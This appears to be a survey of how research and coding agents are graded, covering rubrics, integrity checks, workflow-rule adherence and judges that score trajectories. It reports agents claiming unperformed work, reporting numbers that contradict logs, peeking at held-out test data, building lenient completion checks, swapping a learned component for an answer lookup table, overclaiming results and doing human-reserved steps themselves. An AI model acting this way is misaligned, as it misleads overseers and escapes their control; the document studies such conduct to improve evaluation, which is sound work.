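Each problem has its own direction rubric and integrity rubric. The direction rubric covers what the follow-up must deliver and establish. The integrity rubric covers faults that would make the work untrustworthy whatever it reported, such as numbers in the paper that do not trace back to the logs. The task description stated all of the conditions, so the agents knew them in advance.

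Nine agents attempted every problem, producing 135 submissions. They had internet access, no time limit, and up to eight high-end GPUs for the problems that needed them. When an agent stopped, the researchers relaunched it to review its own work, up to five times. A judge running GPT-6 Astra then graded each submission's paper, code and logs four times, and a criterion passed only if at least three of the four verdicts were favourable.

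To be valid, a submission had to pass every criterion for integrity, completeness (the required deliverables) and sufficiency (the scientist's conditions for success). None of the 135 submissions did, and 114 failed at least one integrity criterion.

| Agent | Integrity criteria passed | Direction criteria passed | Submissions passing every integrity criterion, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 |
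| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 |

The all-or-nothing rule explains part of this result. GPT-6 Astra passed nearly 98% of the integrity criteria and still had four submissions rejected. If passing 90% of the criteria were enough, 13 of its 15 submissions would pass on integrity and four would meet the scientist's conditions for success. The bottom six agents in the table would still have no submissions that passed on integrity. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best-scoring agent, which is a reason for some caution about its lead.

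The most common integrity failures were mismatches between the paper and its code, found in 90 submissions, and reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, found in 85. In 68 submissions, the paper claimed work that the agent had not done. In 23, the agent used held-out data during development, which the gate in the classifier rubric is meant to catch.

Only one submission was complete. In 128, the required files or records were inadequate. The required records included plans written before the evaluation, training logs for each seed and records of what the agent had attempted, much like the evidence that the classifier rubric needs. An agent can do sound work and keep poor records, so some of these failures may not reflect poor science. But 83 submissions also missed the scientific targets.

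The researchers read 64 trajectories themselves to find out what had gone wrong. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of its schedule. It then built its completion check from that schedule, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs finished without covering the four omitted experiments. In 34 trajectories, the agent noticed an unmet requirement and either documented it or settled for a weaker solution. In 21, it narrowed the task without permission.

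### Grading the work or its products

Most rubrics for research agents grade products, even when their criteria concern method and reasoning.

| Rubric | Source of the criteria | What the judge reads | What it grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PaperBench* | A published paper and one of its authors | The agent's replication | Product |
| Sharma and colleagues | Experts' view of a good answer | The final report | Product |
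| *ResearchClawBench* | A hidden published paper | Mainly the final report | Product |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | A bug report and the surrounding code | The final patch | Product |
| Lee and colleagues | A scientist's conditions for success | Paper, code and logs | Product, and process where the logs record it |

*MLR-Bench* also gives its judges the execution log when they assess the experiments. Lee and colleagues also require records as part of the deliverables. If the agent must submit a timestamped plan and a log for each seed, a judge can assess some of its conduct without reading everything it wrote. But the agent decides what goes into its records. It could check the test set repeatedly and leave those checks out, so the classifier rubric tells judges to look for them in the trajectory.

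Raghavendra and colleagues deliberately left out the trajectory because earlier work had shown that an agent's written reasoning can unduly influence a judge.

The benchmarks also differ on whether the agent may see the criteria. *PaperBench* hides its rubric so that agents cannot tailor their work to it. Lee and colleagues disclosed their conditions, so any agent that failed had been told what the scientist wanted. Disclosure seems fair for house rules, such as using the test set only once. But when a benchmark tests whether the agent can decide which analyses a question needs, disclosing the rubric gives away part of the answer.

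### Rubrics drafted by machines

Expert rubrics take 28 hours per question, which is too long for many uses. Raghavendra and colleagues tested having an agent write the rubrics instead, for software repair tasks. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, explored the code and wrote criteria in four groups: whether the edits were minimal, whether they met the request, whether they avoided cheating such as weakening tests, and whether the program would run properly. It weighted each criterion from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then judged whether each criterion was met, without running any code.

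The researchers used the rubric scores to choose among 16 patches for each of 500 real bugs. With patches from the small model Qwen3-Coder, selection by rubric score found a working patch 54.2% of the time, compared with 50.2% for a judge with no rubric, 49.0% for tests written by an agent, and 39.6% for random choice. Perfect selection would have reached 65.6%. The rubrics cost about $0.29 per bug and the tests about $0.52. When the rubric writer could not see the code, the success rate fell by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder's patches and by 4.0 points for patches from a second model.

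These rubrics still contained a lot of noise. The researchers had GPT-5 examine patches that passed the official tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. It classed 54% of the failed criteria as useful, for example because the patch had treated a symptom and missed the cause. The other 46% were redundant, over-specified or otherwise misaligned. Even human developers' fixes averaged only 0.82, partly because some criteria specified too narrowly where an edit should go. That much noise may be tolerable when choosing the best of 16 patches, but it is more worrying in training, which the researchers did not try.

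AutoSciRub, the system in *Learning to Evaluate Before Improving* (2026), writes a rubric for the research agent to use. Before any experiments begin, it breaks a loosely worded task into small scientific goals, compares them with the literature and the available data, and turns them into criteria. The agent follows these criteria while it works, checks its results against them, and revises whatever falls short.

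Using a machine-written rubric to plan and revise raised scores on *ResearchClawBench* by an average of 2.08 points across three language models and 2.95 points across three agent programs. These gains are small on a 100-point scale, but not trivial when the best agents score around 20. On 20 tasks from another benchmark, AstaBench, the average gain was 16.8 points. Because the benchmarks' own graders produced the scores, the results show that such a rubric can help an agent plan and revise, but not that it would grade as an expert does.

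*FinAutoRubric* (2026) compares machine-written rubrics with expert ones by using both to score the same answers from financial research agents. Its own machine-written rubrics, drafted with expert guidance, came closest to the expert scores on two of three benchmarks, but their lead over the best rival method was mostly within the noise. *PaperGym* (2026) generates criteria from published papers to train models to write research plans.

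Models may be most useful for writing the first draft of a rubric. Sharma and colleagues found that when a model rewrote and expanded finished expert criteria, judges agreed with people much less often. Lee and colleagues had a model write the first draft and scientists correct it, making between seven and eight edits per problem on average. So few edits might mean that the drafts were good, or that the scientists were anchored to them, as Sharma and colleagues feared.

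### What experts cannot put into criteria

Lee and colleagues also tested how well the scientists' rubrics covered expert criticisms. They showed the original papers' authors anonymous follow-up papers by three agents and collected the authors' comments. The rubrics addressed all 41 comments on whether a paper had met its goal, 94% of 133 comments on major weaknesses, and 75% of 73 comments on scientific quality and impact. With so few papers, the true share for quality and impact could be anywhere from about half to all.

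Some of the missing comments would be hard to turn into criteria. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story". Another objected that a paper summarised earlier work without showing how it had motivated the new method. Two criteria addressed that point, and the judge considered them met because the paper compared its method with several others. The scientist agreed that the paper made these comparisons, but they didn't explain why the method took the form it did.

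It is also hard to write a general rule for when an agent should give up. GPT-5.6 Sol tried hard to improve a method, acknowledged that it still missed its targets, and wrote the paper anyway. Lee and colleagues counted this as a failure to backtrack. A criterion that rewarded persistence would catch such cases, but it would also reward agents for wasting their budget on a hopeless idea. An expert can often tell from the results whether persisting was worthwhile, but would struggle to specify beforehand how to tell.

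Whether a question is worth pursuing may be the hardest judgement to write into a rubric. In *Into the Unknown* the scientists chose the questions, and in *ResearchClawBench* the experts selected papers they already considered valuable, so people had made that judgement before any criteria were written. *MLR-Bench* lets agents propose their own ideas, but it has to judge them on broad dimensions such as novelty and significance.

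Research ideas are hard to grade before anyone has tried them. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which the apparent novelty of ideas from language models largely disappeared once people carried them out. A rubric can require the agent to explain why a question matters and check whether someone has already answered it, but an agent could do both and still spend six days on a question no expert in the field would have chosen.

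## Grading adherence to a team's workflow

A team's way of working is often easier to turn into criteria than an expert's taste in questions, because most of its rules concern events that leave a record. For the classifier task, with a few rules added, the criteria might look like this:

| Kind of rule | House rule | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Required step | Run the unchanged classifier | Run log |
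| Order | Log a hypothesis before each experiment | Times of log entries and job starts |
| Record | Keep the training log for every seed | Saved files |
| Approval | Get a team member's agreement before using the test set | That person's message, dated before the test |
| Limit | Stay within the compute budget and train only on the supplied pictures | Job scheduler, download history |
| Condition | A job that crashed may run again without a new hypothesis | Error message in the trajectory |

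Some research systems already work under such rules. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), the agents fixed their predictions and acceptance criteria before analysing the measurements, and a safety agent had to approve each experiment. In *PersonaScienceBench* (2026), a simulated researcher must approve an agent's approach before the agent can submit a result. *Automating ML for Science* gives its agents a resource limit and a list of records to produce at every iteration.

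A workflow rule also needs limits on where it applies. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each rule into four parts: the required behaviour, the files it covers, the condition that activates it and any exception. The template in *AgentGuard* (2026) also states what the agent should do instead of the forbidden action. If a rule's activating condition never arises, the grader should mark the rule "not applicable", as in *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents follow instructions. Otherwise, an agent whose jobs never crashed would earn credit for handling crashes correctly.

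### Two rules for a script and one for a judge

A script can check the criterion "log a hypothesis before each experiment" if every log entry includes the number of its experiment. The script gets each training job's start time from the scheduler, finds the entry with the same number, and checks whether the entry was written before the job started. If nine of twelve jobs have an earlier entry, the criterion is partly met. The entry times should come from the trajectory, because an agent can type any date into a file. The script doesn't assess the quality of a hypothesis, so "this may help" would pass.

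For "baseline first", the script finds the first training job in the run log and compares a fingerprint of the job's code with a fingerprint of the code the team supplied. It then checks that the job finished and that its accuracy was within one percentage point of the team's figure. The fingerprint should leave out settings such as file paths, or an agent that only corrected a path would fail.

Now suppose the team adds a rule that the agent may repeat an experiment to measure how much the result varies, but not to get a better number. A script can find the repeats, but the commands look the same either way, so a judge has to read what the agent wrote before it launched the job. *RIDAR* (2026), a system that monitors research agents for integrity violations, tells its judge to go by the purpose the agent stated at the start, not by how it described the output afterwards, and to count an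 attempt to game the evaluator as a violation even if it failed. Judging by stated purpose only works if the agent states its purpose honestly.

### What teams write down for their agents

Software teams have started writing down their workflows for coding agents, mostly in files called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agents read when they start work. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) covers 22,854 popular and active code repositories, about a quarter of which had at least one of the two files. The median set of instructions was 818 words long. Rules about workflow appeared in 85.4% of the sets, and 49.7% had a rule about verifying work before declaring it done.

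More than half of the sets tied some rule to a particular moment in the workflow, and a similar share stated an exception, so the sets often include the conditions a grader needs. However, 74.0% of the instructions gave no reason. Language models did the classifying, and they matched Zarzycki's choice of subject area only 43% to 50% of the time, so the figures for particular subjects are rough.

Many of these instructions leave no trace in the finished work. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from 621 versions of such files. Only 58.6% were both explicit and concrete enough to act on, and 44.0% could also be checked from the files an agent changes. The last figure is probably too high, since a human check of a sample put it at 27.7%. An instruction to run the linter, a program that flags style problems, is clear, but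 the changed files don't show whether the agent followed it. The command would appear in the trajectory, which is a good reason to give graders of workflow the whole run.

### Code that passes its tests and breaks the rules

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-CC, a benchmark that measures how often agents break a project's rules while fixing its bugs. Claude Opus 5 read the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects and wrote a short checking program for each of 823 mandatory rules. Each program finds what the rule applies to, such as every commit (a saved set of changes), then tests whether the agent complied. Two engineers reviewed 150 of the programs and accepted 87.2%.

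Many rules are hard to check exactly with code, and 529 of the 823 programs are approximations of some kind. For example, in Django, a web framework, the first line of a commit message should be in the past tense and end with a full stop. The full stop is easy to check, but for the tense, the program looks for a verb that ends in "-ed" or appears on a list of 118 irregular forms. Its results matched a human reader's on 99.6% of 3,661 commits.

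Agents built on four models then attempted 500 bug fixes, each with commits and a written proposal to merge the change. They broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. Even when the fix passed its tests, the agent broke on average 7.7 of 22.6 applicable rules. Dang and colleagues found half of these violations in the trajectory, such as failing to run the test suite before committing, so someone who inspected only the final patch would miss them.

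Agents broke the rules partly because they did not read them. They had the addresses of the guidelines and an instruction to look there first, but tried to fetch them in only 28.9% of runs. When the researchers put all the rules in one local file, most agents opened it, and compliance rose by about nine percentage points. It still averaged only 64% to 67%, depending on the software around the model. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which were not the strongest available.

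He and colleagues used a stricter standard on 121 programming tasks from six Python projects. A solution counted as a joint success only if it passed every test and followed every rule that applied. They compared agents working as usual with agents that could consult RepoNorm, a system that collects a project's rules in advance and checks them against its code and history.

| Model | Passed all tests | Passed tests and followed every rule | Passed all tests, with RepoNorm | Passed tests and followed every rule, with RepoNorm |
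|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.5% | 3.3% | 68.6% | 8.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 44.6% | 2.5% | 52.1% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30.6% | 0.8% | 36.4% | 1.7% |

Without RepoNorm, well over 90% of the solutions that passed their tests broke at least one rule. This figure may overstate the problem, because a single broken rule is enough to fail a solution. One agent passed 171 checks of a new feature, wrote tests and updated the documentation, but left out the required changelog entry. The agents mostly followed rules about how the program should behave. They followed only 25% to 34% of the rules about tests, documentation, changelogs and style, and RepoNorm raised that to between 33% and 49%. The gains in the table are within the range of random variation.

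In trials on specially written patches, the checks passed all 1,010 compliant cases and caught 302 of 341 deliberate violations. The 39 missed violations all involved misleading documentation, because the documentation check tested only whether the documentation had changed.

Voria and colleagues looked at commits that agents had made in real projects. They could test 2,053 instructions, and agents followed the average instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. But agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%, so a team that spot-checks a few rules learns little about the others. Instructions about the development process averaged only 34.0%, but there were just 50 of them.

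These rates are less certain than the benchmark results. Half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, although most were still all-or-nothing when the researchers kept only instructions that applied to at least five. A human reviewer judged that only 71.3% of a sample of the checking scripts tested the right thing. Nobody ran the agents without the files, so some of the apparent compliance may be what the agents would have done anyway.

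Agents may have particular trouble with rules that tell them to hold back. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on projects with rules about AI help. A script checked the plain facts, and a judge answered the remaining questions, citing evidence from the trajectory. Depending on the agent, the agents properly disclosed the AI's involvement in 17% to 40% of runs and ran a required check in 4% to 92%. But no agent declined to contribute to a project that bans AI contributions, and in the 37 runs with a step reserved for humans, no agent left that step to a human. When told which rule they had broken and asked to correct it, the agents did much better at disclosure and checking, but they handed over the reserved step in only three of the 37 runs. The sample is small, but the result is discouraging for any workflow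 that relies on agents to seek approval.

Agents can follow a clear rule when they are given one. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), agents followed a single written rule about data formats in 59 of 60 trials, even though all the existing code did the opposite. Without the rule, they never chose the required format. The low rates elsewhere may therefore come more from the difficulty of finding many rules and applying them together than from difficulty obeying any one of them.

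### Do the findings carry over to research teams?

All of this evidence comes from software teams. There seems to be no comparable study of how well agents follow a research team's written workflow, and adherence rates there could be higher or lower. Software projects have many small rules about form, while a research team may have fewer rules that matter more.

The nearest evidence concerns protocols set by a paper or a benchmark. The agents in Lee and colleagues' study knew which records they had to submit, but nearly all of their submissions were incomplete. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce machine-learning experiments in 30 long runs. Some agents quietly used less data or fewer training steps than the protocol required. Some replaced a component that was supposed to learn with a lookup table that already held the answers. The code still ran without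 errors and produced plausible numbers.

Such departures can be hard to find even when records are kept. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes audit agents that search research records for test-set leakage and forbidden downloads. These agents missed errors when the relevant evidence was hard to locate or distinguish from other material. Requiring every log entry to carry its experiment number would help both an auditor and the timestamp script.

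### When a workflow makes the agent worse

The main objection to grading adherence is that the agent may know a better way to work than the team does. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, Wen and colleagues found that too much structure badly hurt their automated researchers. Agents did worse with a fixed cycle (propose ideas, make a plan, write code, run quick tests, run the full training, analyse the results and repeat) than with no workflow at all. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, the cycle rushed agents through planning into full-scale execution, whereas agents without a workflow first tested the assumption with a small experiment. The finding comes from development logs and was not validated at full scale, but the explanation is plausible. Training on adherence could make the problem worse, because the agent would learn to follow the cycle even when it had a good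 reason not to.

Some structure did help. Agents made faster progress and reached a higher final score when each started from a different, deliberately vague research direction. Giving them specific ideas written in advance made progress much slower.

Someone who favours grading workflow can reply that rules of conduct are different from prescribed steps. An agent told to report failed attempts and leave the test set alone until the end can still choose which experiment to run next. Wen and colleagues did not compare agents with and without such rules, so their finding doesn't count against the rules. Their agents also gamed the score without a prescribed workflow, so a team that drops the fixed cycle still needs rules of conduct.

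Dang and colleagues come closer to testing the reply. When they supplied all the rules in one file, agents obeyed more of them, and the share of bugs fixed fell by less than one percentage point on average. Most of the rules concerned documentation, style and tests, and few told the agent how to find the bug. This suggests that agents can follow many rules of that sort without performing worse, at least on software.

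But rules can worsen an agent's results even when they don't prescribe a sequence of steps. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), adding a file of rules cut one coding agent's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores barely changed. Two of the rules conflicted on these tasks. One required a safeguard against repeated requests, and the other required agents to do exactly what the task specified. The three agents whose scores barely changed gave priority to the task.

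The distinction between rules of conduct and steps is also imprecise, since "Log a hypothesis before each experiment" is both. Requiring a page per entry would give agents a reason to avoid the quick, cheap experiments that served Anthropic's researchers well, but requiring only a sentence adds almost no work. It is more useful to ask whether a rule protects other people's ability to trust the result or dictates the agent's next move. The baseline rule protects that trust and leaves the agent free to choose what to try next.

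Some workflow rules can both help and hinder research. The supervisor in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) is not allowed to propose questions, methods or code changes, but it makes each agent keep to an approved direction for at least 60 "ticks" of the system's clock. That minimum could have helped the agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study that cut its planned exploration short. It could also keep an agent working on an idea after its first experiment has refuted it.

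### Grading a justified departure

Even a good rule will sometimes be wrong, so the team should write down the exceptions it can foresee. Yu and colleagues do this for jobs that run out of memory. The agent may process fewer images at a time, but it may not shrink them from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64, because that would change the experiment. A specific exception like this is much easier to grade than permission to adapt the protocol "when appropriate".

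A waived criterion should drop out of the score. In the example from the previous section, an agent earned 7.5 points out of 10, with none of the 2 points for the criterion on several random seeds. If the team waives that criterion because the compute budget ran out, the score rises from 0.75 to 7.5 ÷ 8, or 0.94. This would reward the agent for using up its budget, so the waiver should apply only if the cause was outside the agent's control, such as a hardware failure, and the scheduler's records should confirm it.

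For departures that nobody foresaw, a judge could ask four questions:

- Did the agent record its reason before it departed from the rule?
- Do the logs support that reason?
- Did the agent protect whatever the rule was meant to protect?
- Did the final report disclose the departure?

An agent would earn full credit for four favourable answers. One that disclosed a departure but had a weak reason might get half credit, and one that concealed a departure would get none. The third question is hard to answer if the team never explained the rule, as is usual in the files that Zarzycki studied. Adding a clause such as "so that we can tell how much each change helped" would tell the judge the rule's purpose.

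The judge in *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* (2026) handles departures similarly. It compares the approximations the task permits with what the agent's report describes. It also classifies problems as critical if they affect scientific correctness or leave a required part unfinished, and as non-critical otherwise. In the classifier task, a late log entry for one minor experiment would be non-critical, and an undisclosed change to the training data would be critical.

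The agent should not be able to excuse itself from a gate, however, because it will find reasons to. If it thinks it needs a second look at the test set, it should have to ask a person. Yang and colleagues' agents rarely stopped to ask, so the team would be wise to keep the test pictures where the agent cannot reach them until someone releases them.

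## How a judge reads and scores a trajectory

Before a judge reads a trajectory, software usually converts and shortens the log. The judge then compares what remains with the rubric, and code turns the verdicts into a score. Evidence can be lost at every step, so two graders using the same rubric can score the same run differently.

### From log to score

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) grades research agents from their logs alone. Agent programs log their runs in different formats, so the grader first converts the log into a standard list of steps. Each step includes the action, its output and the agent's notes. Code also marks whether the step gathered new evidence, changed the agent's own files or submitted a result. A separate file supplies task rules that the log leaves out. For the classifier task, this file would state that the agent may use the test set only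 once.

Conversion cannot restore what the software never logged. On one benchmark, outside auditors had found cheating in 11 runs. Shi and colleagues flagged ten of them but missed the other because the script that prepared that run's training data was never logged.

A long run may not fit into one call to the judge, since a single training job can print thousands of lines. If the grader keeps only the first and last 50 lines of each output, a test accuracy printed on line 900 disappears, and the agent passes a gate it should have failed. A summary might preserve that line, but the judge then sees only what the summarizing model selected. Shi and colleagues keep the text and have the judge read five steps at a time. This way, the judge never sees a hypothesis at step 3 together with its result at step 40, so the grader has to connect them later. Scripted checks, such as a search for every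 command that opens the test set, should therefore run on the full log.

In *ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), each rubric item specifies the file that should contain the evidence. For each item, the judge returns a rating from 0 to 4, the location of the evidence and a short reason. It must also treat the agent's files as untrusted, so that an instruction hidden in them cannot change the rubric.

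Citations make a judge's verdict easier to check, but a verdict with accurate citations can still be wrong. If the judge quotes a log line giving the baseline accuracy, code can confirm that the line exists, but not that the agent had left the classifier unmodified. For some criteria, there is no line to quote. To show that the agent used the test set only once, for example, the judge must know that no other step used it.

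Finally, code computes a total score from the ratings. Jiang and colleagues average the ratings within each part of the rubric and combine the parts with fixed weights. Missing evidence counts against the agent, usually as a rating of 0 or 1. If the judge fails, for example by returning malformed output, the run gets no score until a call to the judge succeeds. The total doesn't show which criteria the agent failed, so the grader should keep the individual ratings.

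### How much to ask in one call

A grader can put the whole rubric into one call or make a separate call for each criterion. If the shortened record is 100,000 tokens long and the rubric has five criteria, the judge reads 100,000 tokens with one call and 500,000 with five, although providers often charge less for text they have recently processed.

*RubricEval* (2026), which tests judges on whether answers follow instructions, found judging more reliable with a separate call for each checklist item. This is probably because a judge working through a whole checklist can miss items. But the advantage may depend on the judge and the material. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a clear difference in accuracy between the two designs for four combinations of judge and test set, but not for the others.

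Graders of agents often choose something in between. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the judge once for each turn, meaning one round of thinking, acting and seeing the result. In each call, the judge scores four dimensions and is told not to let one overall impression set all four scores.

| Grader | What one judge call covers | What receives a score | Reported cost of grading one run |
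|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Five steps of the log, or one narrow question | Four aspects of the whole run | Median of 652 calls |
| Wu and colleagues | One turn, on four dimensions | Each turn, then their average | About 51,000 input tokens, or 21% of what the agent read |
| Jiang and colleagues | One research stage or part of one | Each rubric item, claim and stage | Nine calls |

Calls differ greatly in length, so these costs are not directly comparable. Shi and colleagues consider their method too expensive to use as a training reward.

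### Scoring every turn

A score for the whole run doesn't show where the agent went wrong, so Wu and colleagues score every turn. In their 320 tasks, agents use tools for everyday work, such as reconciling sales records or planning a trip, rather than for research.

Good work looks different at different points in a run, so the judge's criteria change with the stage. In a task with three sales files, an agent gets top marks for efficiency if it reads all three at once. Later, when it calculates, it gets top marks for verification if it checks that the matched and unmatched records add up to the total. The judge sees the conversation only up to the turn it is scoring. Each turn's score is:

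turn score = goal alignment × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × use of information + 0.2 × verification)

In one published run, the agent had to find a university experiment and work out the volume of a fish bag. It gave the right answer after a detour:

| Turn | What the agent did | Goal alignment | Efficiency | Use of information | Verification | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for the experiment | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.860 |
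| 2 | Opened a relevant page but took only part of what it needed | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.630 |
| 3 | Opened an irrelevant page | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.066 |
| 4 | Found the right source | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.738 |
| 5 | Compared other sources | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.738 |
| 6 | Gave the answer after checking it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.940 |

The average is 0.662. Without the third turn it would be 0.78, so the detour in that turn lowered the average by about 0.12. But verification gets a default score of 0.5 in the first five turns, because there may be nothing to verify yet, so even a flawless early turn scores only 0.9.

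Averaging scores over turns is a poor way to catch rare but serious faults. If an agent takes 200 turns on the classifier task and trains on the test pictures in one of them, that turn can lower the average by at most 0.005. A rule this important needs a pass/fail check outside the average.

Wu and colleagues also used the scores to choose training examples. They fine-tuned models on 5,000 randomly chosen successful trajectories or on the 5,000 successful ones with the highest process scores. The largest model's average task score was 0.551 with the random set and 0.637 with the selected set. At least for everyday tasks, then, the turn scores added useful information beyond whether a trajectory succeeded.

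### Following each claim to its evidence

A research project often has to establish several claims, and a good average score over turns may hide that one of them has no support. Jiang and colleagues therefore track each claim separately. They built their main task from a published paper on decoding movement from brain recordings. The agents had to establish ten claims, each with a fixed test of success. One claim was that the decoder would still work after losing most of the recorded neural units, which required it to keep at least 60% of its performance with only 20% of the units.

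The agents logged each attempt and said when they thought they had established a claim. Software outside their control timestamped each entry, and any later change to an entry would be detectable. After the run, the judge matched the attempts to the ten claims and used the submitted files and logs to decide whether each claim had passed its test.

In the first set of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol reported success on eight claims, but the judge confirmed only three. For the claim about lost units, the agent had tested only the case where 70% remained. For a claim about speed, it had timed one of the three subjects and reported a time instead of the required ratio. Its experiments were real, but they tested narrower claims than required. GPT-6 Astra also reported success on eight claims, and the judge confirmed four. Agents sometimes reported too few successes as well. Kimi K3 reported two but met three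 claims.

Across nine systems, the judge confirmed 14 of 90 claims, and a second judge confirmed only five. Most systems had done more useful work than these counts reflect. The rubric also scores how far the agent took each claim, and a complete, sound experiment earns 3 out of 4 even if its result is negative.

Jiang and colleagues also score seven research stages, from the literature review to the final paper. A low score at one stage may result from an earlier mistake, because a bad plan makes good experiments harder. To separate an agent's weakness at a stage from the effects of earlier mistakes, they reran three agents, starting every stage with materials drawn from the published paper. Scores for carrying out the experiments rose by 19 to 31 points out of 100. A team that wants to know whether its agent is bad at experiments or bad at planning would need a similar comparison.

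### Counting opportunities instead of asking for a grade

Shi and colleagues use the judge to label parts of the log and answer narrow questions, but not to rate the run as a whole. Code calculates the grade. Neither the judge nor the code is given a reference answer or the run's final score, so a lucky result cannot raise the grade.

The judge first writes "cards" about what happened. An action card might record that the agent tested an expectation, gathered evidence, carried out work or revised earlier work. A statement card might record a belief, a prediction, a question or an untested assumption. Each card must quote the step it came from, and code discards the card if the quotation does not appear word for word in that step.

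The judge then answers questions about how the cards relate, such as whether a given experiment tests a given prediction. It answers each question three times independently, and the code uses the majority answer to build an event graph, a network that links the agent's statements to the actions that test them. Suppose the agent in the classifier task predicts that rotating the training pictures will raise validation accuracy. The code marks the prediction as untested at first, then as supported if a later job shows higher accuracy, or as contradicted if accuracy falls.

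Most scores follow one rule:

score = opportunities taken ÷ opportunities offered

For example, each experiment is an opportunity to read the result and draw a conclusion. In one published run, the agent launched 62 experiments. For 30 of them, it read the result and drew a conclusion that it did not later withdraw, which gives a score of 30 ÷ 62 = 0.48. The agent also made 59 checks. Of these, 33 changed the status of a statement, for instance from untested to supported, which gives a score of 33 ÷ 59 = 0.56. The other 26 repeated a known answer or tested nothing that the agent had written down. The run's grade for experiments is the average of the two scores, 0.52.

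The evidence also contradicted three research ideas in the run. The agent repaired each idea or explained why it had failed, but the system reports no revision score because it requires at least five such opportunities. This minimum avoids rewarding an agent on very little evidence, though it leaves some short runs without a revision score.

A third grade covers whether the agent's beliefs rest on results it has seen. The fourth, for reward hacking, is calculated differently, as 1 ÷ (1 + number of violations), so one violation gives a score of 0.5 and three give 0.25. The length of the run doesn't affect this score, which avoids the problem with averaging over 200 turns.

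An agent that knew these rules might try to raise its grade by writing more. Shi and colleagues designed defences against five ways of doing this:

- **Stating many trivial hypotheses.** A hypothesis earns nothing until the agent runs something that tests it.
- **Presenting tool output as its own insight.** The system checks when the information first appeared in the log.
- **Citing its own earlier thoughts as evidence.** Only links to executed actions count.
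- **Admitting mistakes without changing anything.** The agent is supposed to revise the work as well.
- **Avoiding predictions that could fail.** Every experiment counts as an opportunity, whether or not the agent said what it expected.

The defence against empty admissions looks weaker than the others, because an agent can also earn credit for revision by stating why an idea failed. The agents in the study did not know about the system, so it is unclear how well any of the defences would work in training.

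The study covers 119 existing runs on 12 tasks. In 91 of them, agents trained a small language model to do better on a benchmark. In another 20 they tried to improve chip designs, and in the other eight they tried to beat a record for training a model quickly. The chip and speed benchmarks had logged the real result of each experiment, so Shi and colleagues could check the agents' conclusions against those results.

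| What the agent concluded | Speed record: share that beat the run's best so far | Chip design: share that beat the run's best so far |
|---|---|---|
| The result was an improvement | 16% | 29% |
| The result was not an improvement | 1% | 20% |
| No stated conclusion | 3% | 31% |

Only 16% to 29% of the claimed improvements were real. On the speed task, results the agents called improvements were still much more likely to be real gains than results they did not. On chip design, the agents' conclusions were almost uninformative. The speed results were so noisy that repeating one configuration changed the result by more than most new ideas did, and 60% of follow-up experiments on that task built on a gain that was not real. A judge could give such an agent full marks for reading every result and acting on it, even though the agent was mostly responding to noise.

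The grades also depend on how much reasoning the log contains. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.08 for experiments and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.51. Shi and colleagues warn that a model whose log omits its reasoning will score low on experiments, because the judge can't find the statements that the experiments tested. These scores are therefore not a fair comparison of two models if only one has its reasoning in the log.

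### Reading files or rerunning code

Luo and colleagues found that a judge does better with the logs and code than with the paper alone. But the files it opens may be wrong.

A grader could also rerun the agent's work. In the classifier task, loading the saved classifier and measuring its accuracy might take a few minutes and would expose a made-up number. Repeating all twelve training jobs would take about as much computing as the agent had used, and the results might differ slightly even if the agent had been honest, because training involves chance. The grader would still need the log to see how often the agent looked at the test set.

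### Measuring process without a judge

If a program can score every version of the agent's work, some process measures need no judge at all. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested seven models on 36 long programming and machine-learning tasks, three times each. The agents had to save a version after every change, and the task's own checker scored the versions from 0 to 1. Fixed formulas then turned these scores and the logs into three measures:

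- **Framing** asks how soon the agent finds a good solution. It averages the best score so far over the early, middle and late parts of the first 20 versions. An agent that scores 0.6 from the start gets 0.6, while one that scores zero until its eleventh version and 0.6 from then on gets 0.2.
- **Execution** asks how often the new versions run and give correct results. Failed attempts to build the program reduce the credit for a version, by up to half.
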